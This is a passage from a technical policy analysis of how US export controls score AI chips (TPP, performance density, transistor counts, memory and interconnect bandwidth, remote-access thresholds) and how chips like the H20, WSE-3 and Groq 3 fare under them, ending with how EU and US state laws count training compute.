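Suppose the only limit were a TPP of 4,800. The H100's performance density is 19.4, so a designer who matched it could make a 240 mm² die with a TPP of about 4,670 and sell it freely. Four of these dies would together outperform an H100 while using 18% more silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density test in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many small chips like this. The 240 mm² die falls in the upper tier because its performance density is the same as the H100's.

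The density limit does not apply to chips that score below 1,600 on performance. At the H100's density, a die of up to 82 mm² scores below 1,600, and ten dies of about that size match an H100. The designer would have to package them separately, because the scores of dies joined on one substrate are added together. Each die would then need its own memory and external connections, and data would move much more slowly between dies than within one. The density test therefore makes combining small chips less attractive but does not rule it out.

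### The limits in square millimetres

Dividing 4,800 by 5.92 gives 811 mm², just under the reticle limit. A larger die reaches a TPP of 4,800 before its density reaches 5.92, so the upper tier's density test affects only smaller dies. Nvidia's A100 is probably the reason for both limits. Its TPP is 4,992 and its area is 826 mm², which gives a density of 6.04, so it narrowly exceeds both.

The lower tier also restricts large dies. A full-reticle die with a density of 1.6 has a TPP of only 1,373, which is below the level at which the entry starts to apply. A single die therefore cannot have a TPP of 2,400 or more with a density below 1.6. The highest TPP it can have outside both tiers is just under 2,400, which requires an area of more than 750 mm².

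A multi-die package can have a higher TPP without being covered, because its area isn't limited in the same way. At 3,000 mm², a density of 1.6 corresponds to a TPP of 4,800. A package with slightly more silicon and a TPP just below 4,800 therefore falls outside both tiers. The table gives the TPP that a data-centre product has to stay below at different areas.

| Area of logic dies | To avoid the upper tier | To avoid both tiers |
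|---|---|---|
| 250 mm² | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 500 mm² | 2,960 | 1,600 |
| 600 mm² | 3,552 | 1,920 |
| 858 mm² (one full reticle) | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 1,716 mm² (two) | 4,800 | 2,746 |
| 2,574 mm² (three) | 4,800 | 4,118 |
| 3,432 mm² (four) | 4,800 | 4,800 |

Nvidia designed three data-centre products for China that come close to these limits. CSET lists all three among the chips that Nvidia made by disabling cores or connections.

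| Chip | Area | TPP | Density | Ceiling for avoiding both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 295 mm² | 1,544 | 5.2 | 1,600 |
| L20 | 609 mm² | 1,912 | 3.1 | 1,949 |
| H20 | 814 mm² | 2,368 | 2.9 | 2,400 |

Each reaches at least 96% of the TPP that its area allows. The H20 uses the same size of die as the H100 with 15% of its score. (The US government later restricted the H20 anyway, because of its memory and connection bandwidth.)

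Chipmakers have long disabled parts of their hardware. Intel switched off a set of instructions on one of its 2021 processors, first through microcode, a kind of built-in software, and later by physically altering the chip. CSET expects US companies to respond to the controls on conventional processors by disabling the circuits that multiply matrices. Because the score is the chip's theoretical maximum performance, an exporter would have a stronger case that the chip complies if the buyer could not reverse the change.

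### Whether extra silicon pays

A company could take a fast die with a TPP just under 4,800 and lower its performance density by surrounding it with inactive silicon, bringing the total area to about 3,000 mm². At the H100's density, the working die would take up 247 mm² and the padding about 2,750 mm².

The silicon for padding is cheap. If a wafer of sixty H100-sized dies costs $20,000, the silicon costs about 41 cents per mm², so the padding would add around $1,100 to a product that might sell for many times that. Padding does not have to work, so defects in it would not add to the cost. Making it on an older process with non-planar transistors would be even cheaper.

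The company gets a less impressive result for its money. The next table compares three ways to stay outside both tiers, using round figures for the limits.

| Design | TPP per package | Silicon per package | Packages to match one H100 | Total silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small die at the H100's density | 1,600 | 82 mm² | 10 | 820 mm² |
| Single large die | 2,400 | 750 mm² | 7 | 5,250 mm² |
| Padded package | 4,800 | 3,000 mm² | 4 | 12,000 mm² |

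A buyer who only wants as much arithmetic as possible would do best with the small dies. Padding helps a buyer who needs fewer, stronger packages, for example because the work requires a lot of communication between them. But each padded package still has less than a third of an H100's peak speed, and packaging 3,000 mm² of logic beside several memory stacks takes advanced assembly capacity that the company could use elsewhere. Nvidia's three Chinese products all used a single die and accepted the lower performance limit.

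Padding a chip with blank silicon to lower its performance density also faces a legal obstacle. The formula counts the area of "logic dies", and a blank piece of silicon is hard to describe as one. In addition, the bureau can tell a company that a particular product needs a licence, so a design that relied on padding might not avoid the requirement for long.

Extra silicon would be harder to object to if it did something useful. A designer could fill the extra area with on-chip memory, which speeds up text generation and adds nothing to TPP. The designer could also use more arithmetic circuits and run them at a lower clock speed, which uses less energy for the same TPP. Either way, the company would have an engineering reason for the large area, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the export limit had influenced the design. Some memory might even add to the counted area by accident,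 because a literal reading of the definition would include the bottom die of a memory stack if it is a logic die with non-planar transistors.

### The WSE-3's low density

The WSE-3 has an estimated TPP of 250,000 and an area of 46,225 mm², which gives it a performance density of 5.4. That is below the upper tier's threshold of 5.92 and less than a third of the H100's 19.4. The two-die B200 has a density of about 22. The WSE-2, with a TPP of 120,000 on the same area as the WSE-3, has a density of 2.6, lower than the H20's.

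None of this affects the WSE-3's classification, because its TPP is 52 times the 4,800 limit. That puts it in the upper tier at the first step, so the exporter doesn't have to calculate a density. To get below 4,800, Cerebras would have to disable 98% of the wafer's arithmetic units.

The density figure still appears in comparisons between chips, and it is easy to get wrong. These are the results of some plausible choices:

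| Chip and assumption | TPP | Area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3, whole chip | 250,000 | 46,225 mm² | 5.4 |
| WSE-3, enabled share of the silicon only | 250,000 | 42,900 mm² | 5.8 |
| WSE-3, without the half used for memory | 250,000 | 23,100 mm² | 10.8 |
| WSE-3, 84 fields at the full reticle limit | 250,000 | 72,072 mm² | 3.5 |
| WSE-3, clock of 1.4 GHz | 323,000 | 46,225 mm² | 7.0 |
| WSE-3, advertised sparse speed | 2,000,000 | 46,225 mm² | 43 |
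| WSE-3 Turbo | 500,000 | 46,225 mm² | 10.8 |
| WSE-3 Turbo, clock of 2.8 GHz | 645,000 | 46,225 mm² | 14.0 |

The rule counts all the area of a logic die, including disabled cores and on-chip memory, which excludes the second, third and fourth rows. The published figures don't show whether the 1.4 GHz row uses the right clock speed, and if it does, the WSE-3 would have a performance density above 5.92. The Turbo uses the same silicon and is above 5.92 whichever clock speed is right, so performance density depends on the product as sold as well as on how it was manufactured.

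If Cerebras sold the wafer in pieces, density would decide which tier applied. One of its 84 fields has an area of 550 mm² and a TPP of about 2,980, so its density is 5.4 and it would be in the lower tier. Two fields still wired together would have a TPP of 5,950, which alone would put them in the upper tier. At 1.4 GHz, a single field would also be in the upper tier, because its density would be 7.0. A single Turbo field has a TPP of 5,950 and would be in the upper tier whatever its density.

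### Counting transistors instead

A chip factory may not know how fast a customer's design will run, especially if another company will package it, but it can see how large the design is. The government therefore gave factories a rougher test in 2023. If a design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory, the factory must treat this as a warning sign and investigate further. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, so the threshold is again just below that chip's count.

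The WSE-3, the largest processor on the market, has 80 times as many transistors as the warning sign requires, but does not trigger it because the test also requires high-bandwidth memory and all the WSE-3's memory is on the wafer. CSET noticed the same weakness for conventional processors, which rarely use high-bandwidth memory, and recommended a separate warning sign for them. A factory is unlikely to overlook an order for a wafer-sized chip, but smaller designs that keep all their memory on the die are more likely to pass unnoticed.

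The foundry rule of January 2025 uses a lower figure. Under this rule, the bureau presumes that advanced logic chips are controlled, but the factory or an approved packaging company can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The transistor count is an estimate based on each die's area multiplied by the maximum transistor density of the manufacturing process. Real designs usually contain fewer transistors. If a process can fit 140 million transistors per mm², 30 billion transistors correspond to 214 mm². The same method gives about 6.5 trillion transistors for the WSE-3, but Cerebras advertises 4 trillion.

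A chip's transistor count is only a rough guide to its speed. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors and the WSE-3 about 63, mostly because so much of the WSE-3's wafer is memory. An H100-style chip with just under 30 billion actual transistors would have a TPP of around 5,900. If its approximate count were also low enough, the factory could overcome the presumption, but the chip would still need a licence because its TPP would be over the limit of 4,800.

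The ceilings are higher for packages without high-bandwidth memory because such chips are normally less useful for AI, but a small die with the WSE-3's design would be an exception. At 140 million transistors per mm², the 2029 ceiling allows a die of about 286 mm². Such a die would have a TPP of about 1,550, below both tiers, and could read its memory at 130 terabytes a second, roughly forty times as fast as an H100. It would hold only 270 megabytes, so a large model would have to be spread over hundreds of these dies. Whether that is practical depends on the links between chips, which neither transistor count nor TPP measures.

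The foundry rule is still in force. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave chip designers more time, until 31 December, to apply for approved status. Applicants may count as authorised for 180 days while they wait. The November rule then left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, and for some whose parent companies are there. Factories that relied on a transistor count for these customers may no longer be able to do so.

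### Limits on total performance

A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from acquiring many permitted chips, or a licensed buyer from acquiring more than the government intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, addressed this by limiting aggregate TPP.

One licence exception let a buyer in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. Larger imports drew on a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The rule also required notification for shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The table converts these totals to numbers of chips, and its last row is the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

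| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s | B200s | WSE-3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment requiring notification | 3.2 million | 202 | 89 | 13 |
| Yearly amount per buyer | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 108 |
| National allocation | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 3,160 |
| Remote access | 12 million | 758 | 333 | 48 |

Totals like these mostly avoid the question of what counts as one chip. If a government had instead allowed each country 50,000 "chips", a country that bought wafer-scale chips would have received sixteen times as much arithmetic performance as one that bought H100s.

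The diffusion rule also barred a company based in a favoured country and holding a worldwide authorisation from placing more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries. The version of the rules on CustomsMobile measures that power as the total TPP of the upper-tier chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own. Rented hardware and lower-tier chips therefore count toward neither the total nor the portion placed outside those countries.

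A share calculated from TPP is accurate only if the TPP scores are. Suppose a company has 16,000 H100s at home and 200 WSE-3s abroad. At dense speeds, the wafers contribute 50 million of the company's 303 million TPP, or 16%. If the wafers were scored at their advertised sparse speed instead, they would appear to contribute 400 million of 653 million, or 61%, and the company would seem to be far over the cap.

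No exporter has had to comply with these allocations. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations between those dates, and CustomsMobile's copy, last checked for updates in August 2026, still included the 25% cap. Anyone who looks up a limit in the regulations has to check separately whether the bureau enforces it.

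### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, a data centre in a third country could lawfully buy controlled chips and rent them to Chinese companies that were not allowed to import them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

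The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this route without declaring remote access an export. It requires a licence to send chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies that are based, or have parent companies, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The bureau reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

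The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power that these customers can use, not the size of the data centre. A centre with 10,000 H100s has a total of 158 million TPP, but it would stay under the threshold if it rented 700 of them to a Chinese company. It would exceed the threshold at 759. With WSE-3s, 48 total exactly 12 million TPP and the 49th would exceed the threshold, although uncertainty about the wafer's clock speed could lower the number to 38. Cerebras's CS-4 system, with three Turbos, has an estimated 1.5 million TPP, so the ninth system would exceed the threshold.

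It is less clear whether the rule adds different customers' computing power together. The bureau's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 400 H100s have 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million together, so they exceed the threshold only if the rule combines them. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and how it aggregates computing power as matters companies should consider commenting on during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. Until the bureau clarifies this, it is safer to add all such customers together.

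The rule also applies the 12 million TPP threshold to the combined total of "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, four sites that each rent 196 H100s to a Chinese customer supply 3.1 million TPP each, or 12.4 million in total. They need a licence if they are linked, but not if they operate independently.

Aggregate TPP does not account for how long the chips are used. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for one day a month would have access to 15.8 million TPP, while one who rented 700 all year would have access to 11.1 million but could do more than twenty times as much work. The threshold is therefore simple to check against a contract, but it is a poor measure of how much computing a customer has done.

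The control covers chips in both tiers of 3A090, and computers and other products that contain them. Chips in neither tier don't count towards the total, so the total has the same weaknesses as the per-chip limits. A data centre full of L20s, or of padded packages if the bureau accepted the padding, could supply any amount of computing power without reaching 12 million in covered TPP.

The rule also applies when an existing data centre changes how it uses its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Centres already supplying more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. To comply, an operator has to count its hardware and also know who ultimately owns its customers.

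### Cerebras's exports to the United Arab Emirates

Cerebras sells a product that exceeds the limit however it is calculated, so its foreign sales depend on licences or licence exceptions. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report, names G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, both in Abu Dhabi, among the significant customers the company needs to keep.

The 2023 rule introduced a licence requirement for country groups that include the Emirates, and the November 2026 rule restores it for the same groups. The 2023 rule treated these destinations much more favourably than China, with a presumption of approval unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country. Even a single WSE-3 wafer needs a licence because of its TPP, despite its low performance density.

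Cerebras can also serve foreign customers without shipping them hardware, by renting them time on wafers in the United States. Under the bureau's long-standing position, this is not an export. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras earned $110.6 million from hardware and $82.8 million from cloud and other services.

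## Testing a chip against limits on memory and connection bandwidth

A chip's TPP does not account for the time its arithmetic circuits spend waiting for data, so regulators have sometimes also limited how fast a chip can move data. Limits on bandwidth between chips mainly affect training, in which thousands of processors exchange results, while limits on memory bandwidth mainly affect text generation.

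Both kinds of limit apply to data that crosses a boundary, so a designer can change the measurement by moving the boundary. The two dies of a Blackwell exchange 10 terabytes a second. All of that traffic would count as input and output if Nvidia packaged the dies separately and kept the same link, but none of it counts now because dies in one package form a single integrated circuit. A wafer-scale chip keeps nearly all its traffic inside the boundary.

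### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote the first version of entry 3A090. It covered a chip only if the chip met both of these conditions:

1. Its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" was 600 gigabytes a second or more, leaving out traffic to volatile memory.
2. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length, came to 4,800 or more.

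HBM is volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so a chip could have any amount of memory bandwidth. "Bidirectional" means that the rates in the two directions are added together. The first condition also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by limiting the rate with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

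The WSE-2's external links carried 1.2 terabits a second, or 150 gigabytes a second each way. The total of 300 in both directions was half the bandwidth limit. Its score of 120,000 was 25 times the limit on speed, but a chip had to reach both limits, so the WSE-2 appears to have fallen outside the entry. This calculation is not an official classification, and it uses the Ethernet links of the system around the wafer. The result would change if the wafer's own contacts could carry twice as much as those links.

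Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, reached the same conclusion and wrote that Cerebras could export the WSE-2 without a licence. This is slightly overstated, because the 2022 rule also created a lower category for any chip with at least 8 trillion operations a second, which required a licence for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Gupta and Reddie also misstate the main test by joining its conditions with "or", which would have brought the wafer under the entry on speed alone. Their conclusion is correct for the main test only because the actual text uses "and".

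Their explanation of the gap is sound, though. If a chip holds all the data and does all the computing for a task, its transfer rate to other chips is a poor measure of how useful it is.

### Why the test lasted only a year

Slowing a chip's connections was a simpler way past the 2022 test than building a wafer. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it sold in China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the unrestricted chips except for slower connections and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. Slower connections do not change a chip's arithmetic score, so the A800 could match the A100's 4,992 and still be outside the entry.

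In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer-rate condition and relied on TPP and performance density. The entry then covered the A800 and H800. The main reason for the change seems to have been to stop companies from avoiding the controls by lowering a chip's transfer rate. The new test also covered the WSE-2, whose speed had always been far over the limit.

The 2023 test did not measure data movement, so it allowed the H20. That chip has 15% of the H100's TPP, but ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that when serving few users at once, it generates up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100, with 25% less delay between tokens. It is faster here because its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

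The government responded in December 2024 by restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. The control covers memory whose bandwidth, divided by the area of its package or stack, exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per mm². A 100 mm² stack reaches that limit at 200 gigabytes a second. The WSE-3 has about 454 gigabytes a second per mm², more than 200 times the limit, but the control applies to memory products, and the WSE-3's memory is part of a processor.

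### The January 2026 rule

Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application to send an upper-tier chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary kind of volatile memory. The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as qualifying chips.

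Under the 2022 test, a chip escaped control if it was weak on either measure. In 2026, a chip must be weak on both to be eligible for case-by-case review, which makes the test much harder to pass with a lopsided design.

The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau also cannot exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count starts when US shipments begin and runs to the date of the application. For example, if a company has shipped 300,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each to US customers, their total TPP is 4.8 billion, so the company can export up to 2.4 billion, or 150,000 chips, to China and Macau.

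Both sides of the comparison refer to the same product, so counting chips would give the same answer as adding up TPP, unless the bureau treated versions with different speeds as one product. Chips designed only for China, as the H20 was, have an allowance of zero because they have no US sales.

The independent laboratory that checks each shipment before export can test a representative sample that it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks TPP, DRAM bandwidth, connection bandwidth and the amount of DRAM in the package. Sampling works well for specifications that every unit shares, but less well for finding a few chips that differ from the rest. If 1% of a large batch ran faster than declared, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those chips only about 40% of the time.

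The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country first. Covington (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25% import tariff. The law firm also reports that China's government told companies in January that it would not approve H200 imports except in special cases, such as academic research. If that continues, China's restrictions may matter more than the American limits.

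### Memory that scores zero

Total DRAM bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and DRAM, whether the DRAM is in the same package or elsewhere. It excludes SRAM, which is built into the processor and is faster than DRAM but takes up more space per bit. All 44 gigabytes of memory on a WSE-3 are SRAM, so its memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second counts as zero, even though it is about 3,200 times the limit.

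Applicants also have to declare "interconnect bandwidth", the total rate over the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links to other circuits in the same package. Traffic between two cores on a wafer never reaches an input or output, so the mesh also counts as zero. Interconnect bandwidth has no upper limit. If a chip reaches DRAM over these inputs and outputs, applicants can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead of DRAM bandwidth, which gives designers another way to stay below the DRAM limit of 6,500.

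None of this helps Cerebras export a complete wafer to China, because the WSE-3's estimated TPP of 250,000 is about twelve times the limit of 21,000, and the WSE-2's is nearly six times the limit. But a piece of a wafer could fall below it. Seven of the WSE-3's 84 fields, still wired together, would have a TPP of about 20,800. They would have 3.7 gigabytes of memory and read it at 1,750 terabytes a second, almost 600 times the rate of an H100. (If the WSE-3 runs at 1.4 GHz, the largest piece below the limit has five fields.) Cerebras doesn't sell such a piece, and it would have to sell one in the United States before it could use the policy.

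### Nvidia's Groq chip

A real chip, Nvidia's Groq 3, comes closer to exploiting the gap. Nvidia licensed technology from the startup Groq for $17 billion in late 2025 and presented the chip in March 2026. It is meant to generate text very quickly and uses SRAM as its main memory. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, with 150 terabytes a second of bandwidth to that memory and 2.5 terabytes a second to other chips.

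StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* gives the chip's speed as 1.2 petaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,200 teraFLOP/s by 8 gives a TPP of 9,600, which is in the upper tier of 3A090, so exporting the chip to China requires a licence. The speed is published without a note about sparsity. If it includes Nvidia's usual doubling for sparsity, the TPP would be exactly 4,800, which is still in the upper tier.

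The Groq 3 is therefore well below 21,000. Its DRAM bandwidth is harder to determine. Nvidia's eight-chip tray can include up to 256 gigabytes of DRAM attached through extra logic and another 128 gigabytes attached through a conventional processor, but Nvidia's specifications for the tray do not give the speed of these connections. Even if a chip used all of its connection bandwidth to read DRAM, however, it would read 2,500 gigabytes a second, which is below the limit of 6,500.

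The chip is within both limits, although its SRAM has 23 times the bandwidth that the limit allows for DRAM. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* gives the bandwidth of the HBM in Nvidia's Rubin GPU as 22 terabytes a second, which would be enough on its own to make that chip fail. The next table shows the results of both tests for the chips discussed so far, calculated from approximate published figures.

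| Chip | TPP | Connections (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 test | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | Yes | 3,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Yes | 8,000 | No |
| WSE-2 | 120,000 | 300 | No | 0 | No |
| WSE-3 | 250,000 | 300 | No | 0 | No |
| Groq 3 | 9,600 | 2,500 | Yes | 2,500 at most | Yes |

The 2022 test would have covered the Groq 3, because a chip with so little memory needs fast links to other chips. It would have missed the wafers, because they have much more memory and can work with slower links.

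The Groq 3's main weakness is its memory capacity. Holding a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes 140 chips. Each of these chips could qualify for case-by-case review and a WSE-3 could not, even though the 140 chips together have the same memory bandwidth as one WSE-3, more memory (70 gigabytes against 44), and more than five times the TPP.

Limits on total TPP partly restrain this. The remote-access limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 1,250 Groq chips or 758 H100s. Together, the Groq chips would have about 80 times the H100s' memory bandwidth but 1% of their memory. A customer who wanted very fast answers from a medium-sized model might prefer the Groq chips, but few customers could train a large model on them.

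The Groq 3 may also fail to qualify because it was not on sale early enough. According to the summary at the start of the January rule, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the bureau published the rule, two months before Nvidia presented the Groq 3. The regulatory text calls for a count of units shipped to US customers but sets no such date. Regulatory text normally carries more legal weight than a summary, so the chip could qualify once US sales begin, but an exporter would want the bureau to confirm this.

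In March, Reuters' *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* (2026) cited two unnamed sources on Nvidia's plans for such a chip. In Republic World's version of the story (2026), one source added that the chips were neither downgraded nor made specifically for China. That statement fits the calculation above, which implies that Nvidia would not have to slow the chip, but it does not establish how the bureau classified the chip or whether it granted a licence.

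### Scoring computers by their connections

The US government once had a formula that took connections into account. For more than a decade, until 2006, it rated computers by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations a second. The exporter rated each processor, put them in order from fastest to slowest and added them up with weights:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

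TP is the rating of one processor, and C is its weight. If the processors shared memory, each one after the fastest had a weight of 0.75. If they had separate memories and exchanged data over links, the weight fell as the machine grew.

| Processor's position | Weight with separate memories |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| 257 and above | 0.30 |

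Slow links reduced a processor's weight further. The exporter added up the data rates of all the links to the processor and divided the total by 20 megabytes a second. If the result was below 1, the exporter multiplied the weight by it. This reduction did not apply to processors 2 to 12 if they were fast enough.

A system of 256 identical processors, each fast enough for that exemption, counts as 192 processors if they share memory. If they have separate memories, it counts as 130 with links of at least 20 megabytes a second and 70 with links of 10 megabytes a second. The formula was meant to account for the fact that processors get less done together when they exchange data slowly.

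### What replaced it in 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) said it gave up the CTP formula because it was hard to calculate and ranked computers badly. CTP equated machines built from cheap, widely available microprocessors with specialised vector supercomputers, which process long lists of numbers with single instructions and mattered more for national security. Even with its elaborate weights, it arguably understated the vector machines' performance.

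Since 1999, people had proposed alternatives to CTP, from counting processors to including memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or both. The bureau rejected them all because they "raised definitional problems" or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

The bureau chose Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which multiplies each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and 0.3 if it is not, and adds the results. The weights came from tests of what fraction of its peak speed each kind of machine achieved, and the bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation. Computers over 0.75 weighted teraFLOP/s fell under the main control, so a vector machine reached the limit at a peak of 0.83 teraFLOP/s and any other machine at 2.5.

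Connections no longer affected a processor's weight, but they still determined which processors to add together. Exporters had to count processors together if they shared memory or worked together through specially designed hardware. They counted processors separately if a local network or software connected them. A thousand ordinary processors at 10 gigaFLOP/s each would score 3, four times the limit, if special hardware joined them. On an office network, each would be counted separately and score 0.003.

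A separate limit on equipment for connecting computers already distinguished between external and internal connections in 2008. That year's version of the control list, *Category 4*, covered external connections faster than 1.25 gigabytes a second but exempted internal ones, such as the buses and backplanes inside a machine.

APP was not designed for AI chips. An H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, which gives an APP of about 20 at the lower weight. A processor that can't calculate with 64-bit floating-point numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is. The WSE-3 would therefore have an APP of zero if, as seems likely, its cores handle only shorter floating-point numbers.

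### Whether weighting would work now

The score could reasonably include connection bandwidth again. TPP is the same for a thousand scattered GPUs as for a thousand tightly connected ones, and it doesn't measure the main advantage of a wafer. Gupta and Reddie want regulators to base limits on particular kinds of AI work, and to justify them with the roofline model and measured utilisation. They also propose requiring companies to submit competitive results to MLPerf, the industry benchmark, before they can get an export licence.

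The next table applies the old composite weights to TPP to show what tends to go wrong. This is only an illustration, because CTP rated individual processors differently.

| Hardware | What counts as one processor | TPP | Weighted TPP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Each of 132 SMs, sharing memory | 15,830 | 11,900 | 75% |
| One WSE-3 | Each of 900,000 cores, with separate memories | 250,000 | 75,000 | 30% |
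| One WSE-3 | The whole wafer | 250,000 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 H100s | Each package | 15.8 million | 5.6 million | 35% |
| 64 WSE-3s | Each wafer | 16 million | 10.9 million | 68% |

The WSE-3 keeps either 30% or 100% of its score, depending on whether each core or the whole wafer counts as the processor. The chip's boundary therefore matters more than it does in plain TPP, which stays the same however the cores are grouped, even though the weighting was meant to make the boundary matter less. The formula would also need frequent revision. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link is 625 times as fast as the 20 megabytes a second that earned full weight, so almost any modern connection would now earn it.

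New weights could correct the numbers, but people would still disagree about what the numbers should represent. In the measurements from earlier sections, one wafer's advantage over a GPU ranged from 8 to 606 times, depending on the task, so a single weight has to favour one task. If the bureau chose large-scale training, for example, it would misjudge chips made for fast text generation.

Companies normally enter MLPerf to show how fast their products are, but an exporter trying to stay below a limit on measured performance would benefit from a slow result. Better software can also raise a chip's measured performance after it has been tested and exported, though not its peak score. He and colleagues, for example, achieved a hundredfold speedup on the WSE-2 through software.

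Simple scores are also easier to check. An outsider can calculate TPP from a data sheet, and a laboratory can confirm it on one chip without seeing the buyer's network. Even so, mistakes are easy to make. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) quotes the TPP formula with its factor of 2, then multiplies 330.3 by 16 without the 2 to get 5,284.8. The answer is right only because 330.3, which the label suggests is the number of multiply-accumulates, is a data-sheet speed that already includes the doubling. A formula with several weights would give exporters and inspectors many more chances to disagree.

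The November 2026 rule follows the 2006 approach. An operator only has to establish whether its data centres are linked, not how well. Each chip in linked centres contributes its full TPP.

The SRAM gap is easier to fix than the lack of weights, because the bureau could extend the existing bandwidth limit to on-chip memory. But every processor has some SRAM. Gupta and Reddie list 40 megabytes on an A100, which uses it to store data from HBM temporarily. A limit that counted all SRAM could exclude ordinary GPUs that the bureau meant to allow.

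A minimum size would avoid most of that. If the limit counted on-chip memory only in chips with more than, say, 200 megabytes of it, the A100 would be unaffected, while the Groq 3 and the seven-field piece of a wafer would fail. Designers might respond with chips that have just under 200 megabytes, but a buyer would then need at least 350 of them to hold the 70-gigabyte model that fits on 140 Groq chips. The bureau would have to define which memory counts and raise the minimum as ordinary processors gained larger caches, but both tasks are manageable compared with agreeing on how to weigh a connection.

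## Counting training runs and clusters against thresholds

Most AI laws with compute thresholds apply them to model training, not hardware. Chip size still matters because people often estimate a model's total training compute from the hardware used.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting that threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

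California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will use the same number. The act's original text also had a cost test, which would have made the result depend on what a developer paid for its chips, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state dropped the test in favour of California's definition.

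### Which operations count

Both states count compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. Neither law lists exclusions or gives a method for estimating it.

The European Commission gives much more detail in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its general rule is that developers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and it gives examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't.

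| Activity | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
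| Training a separate reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Need not count | Not mentioned |

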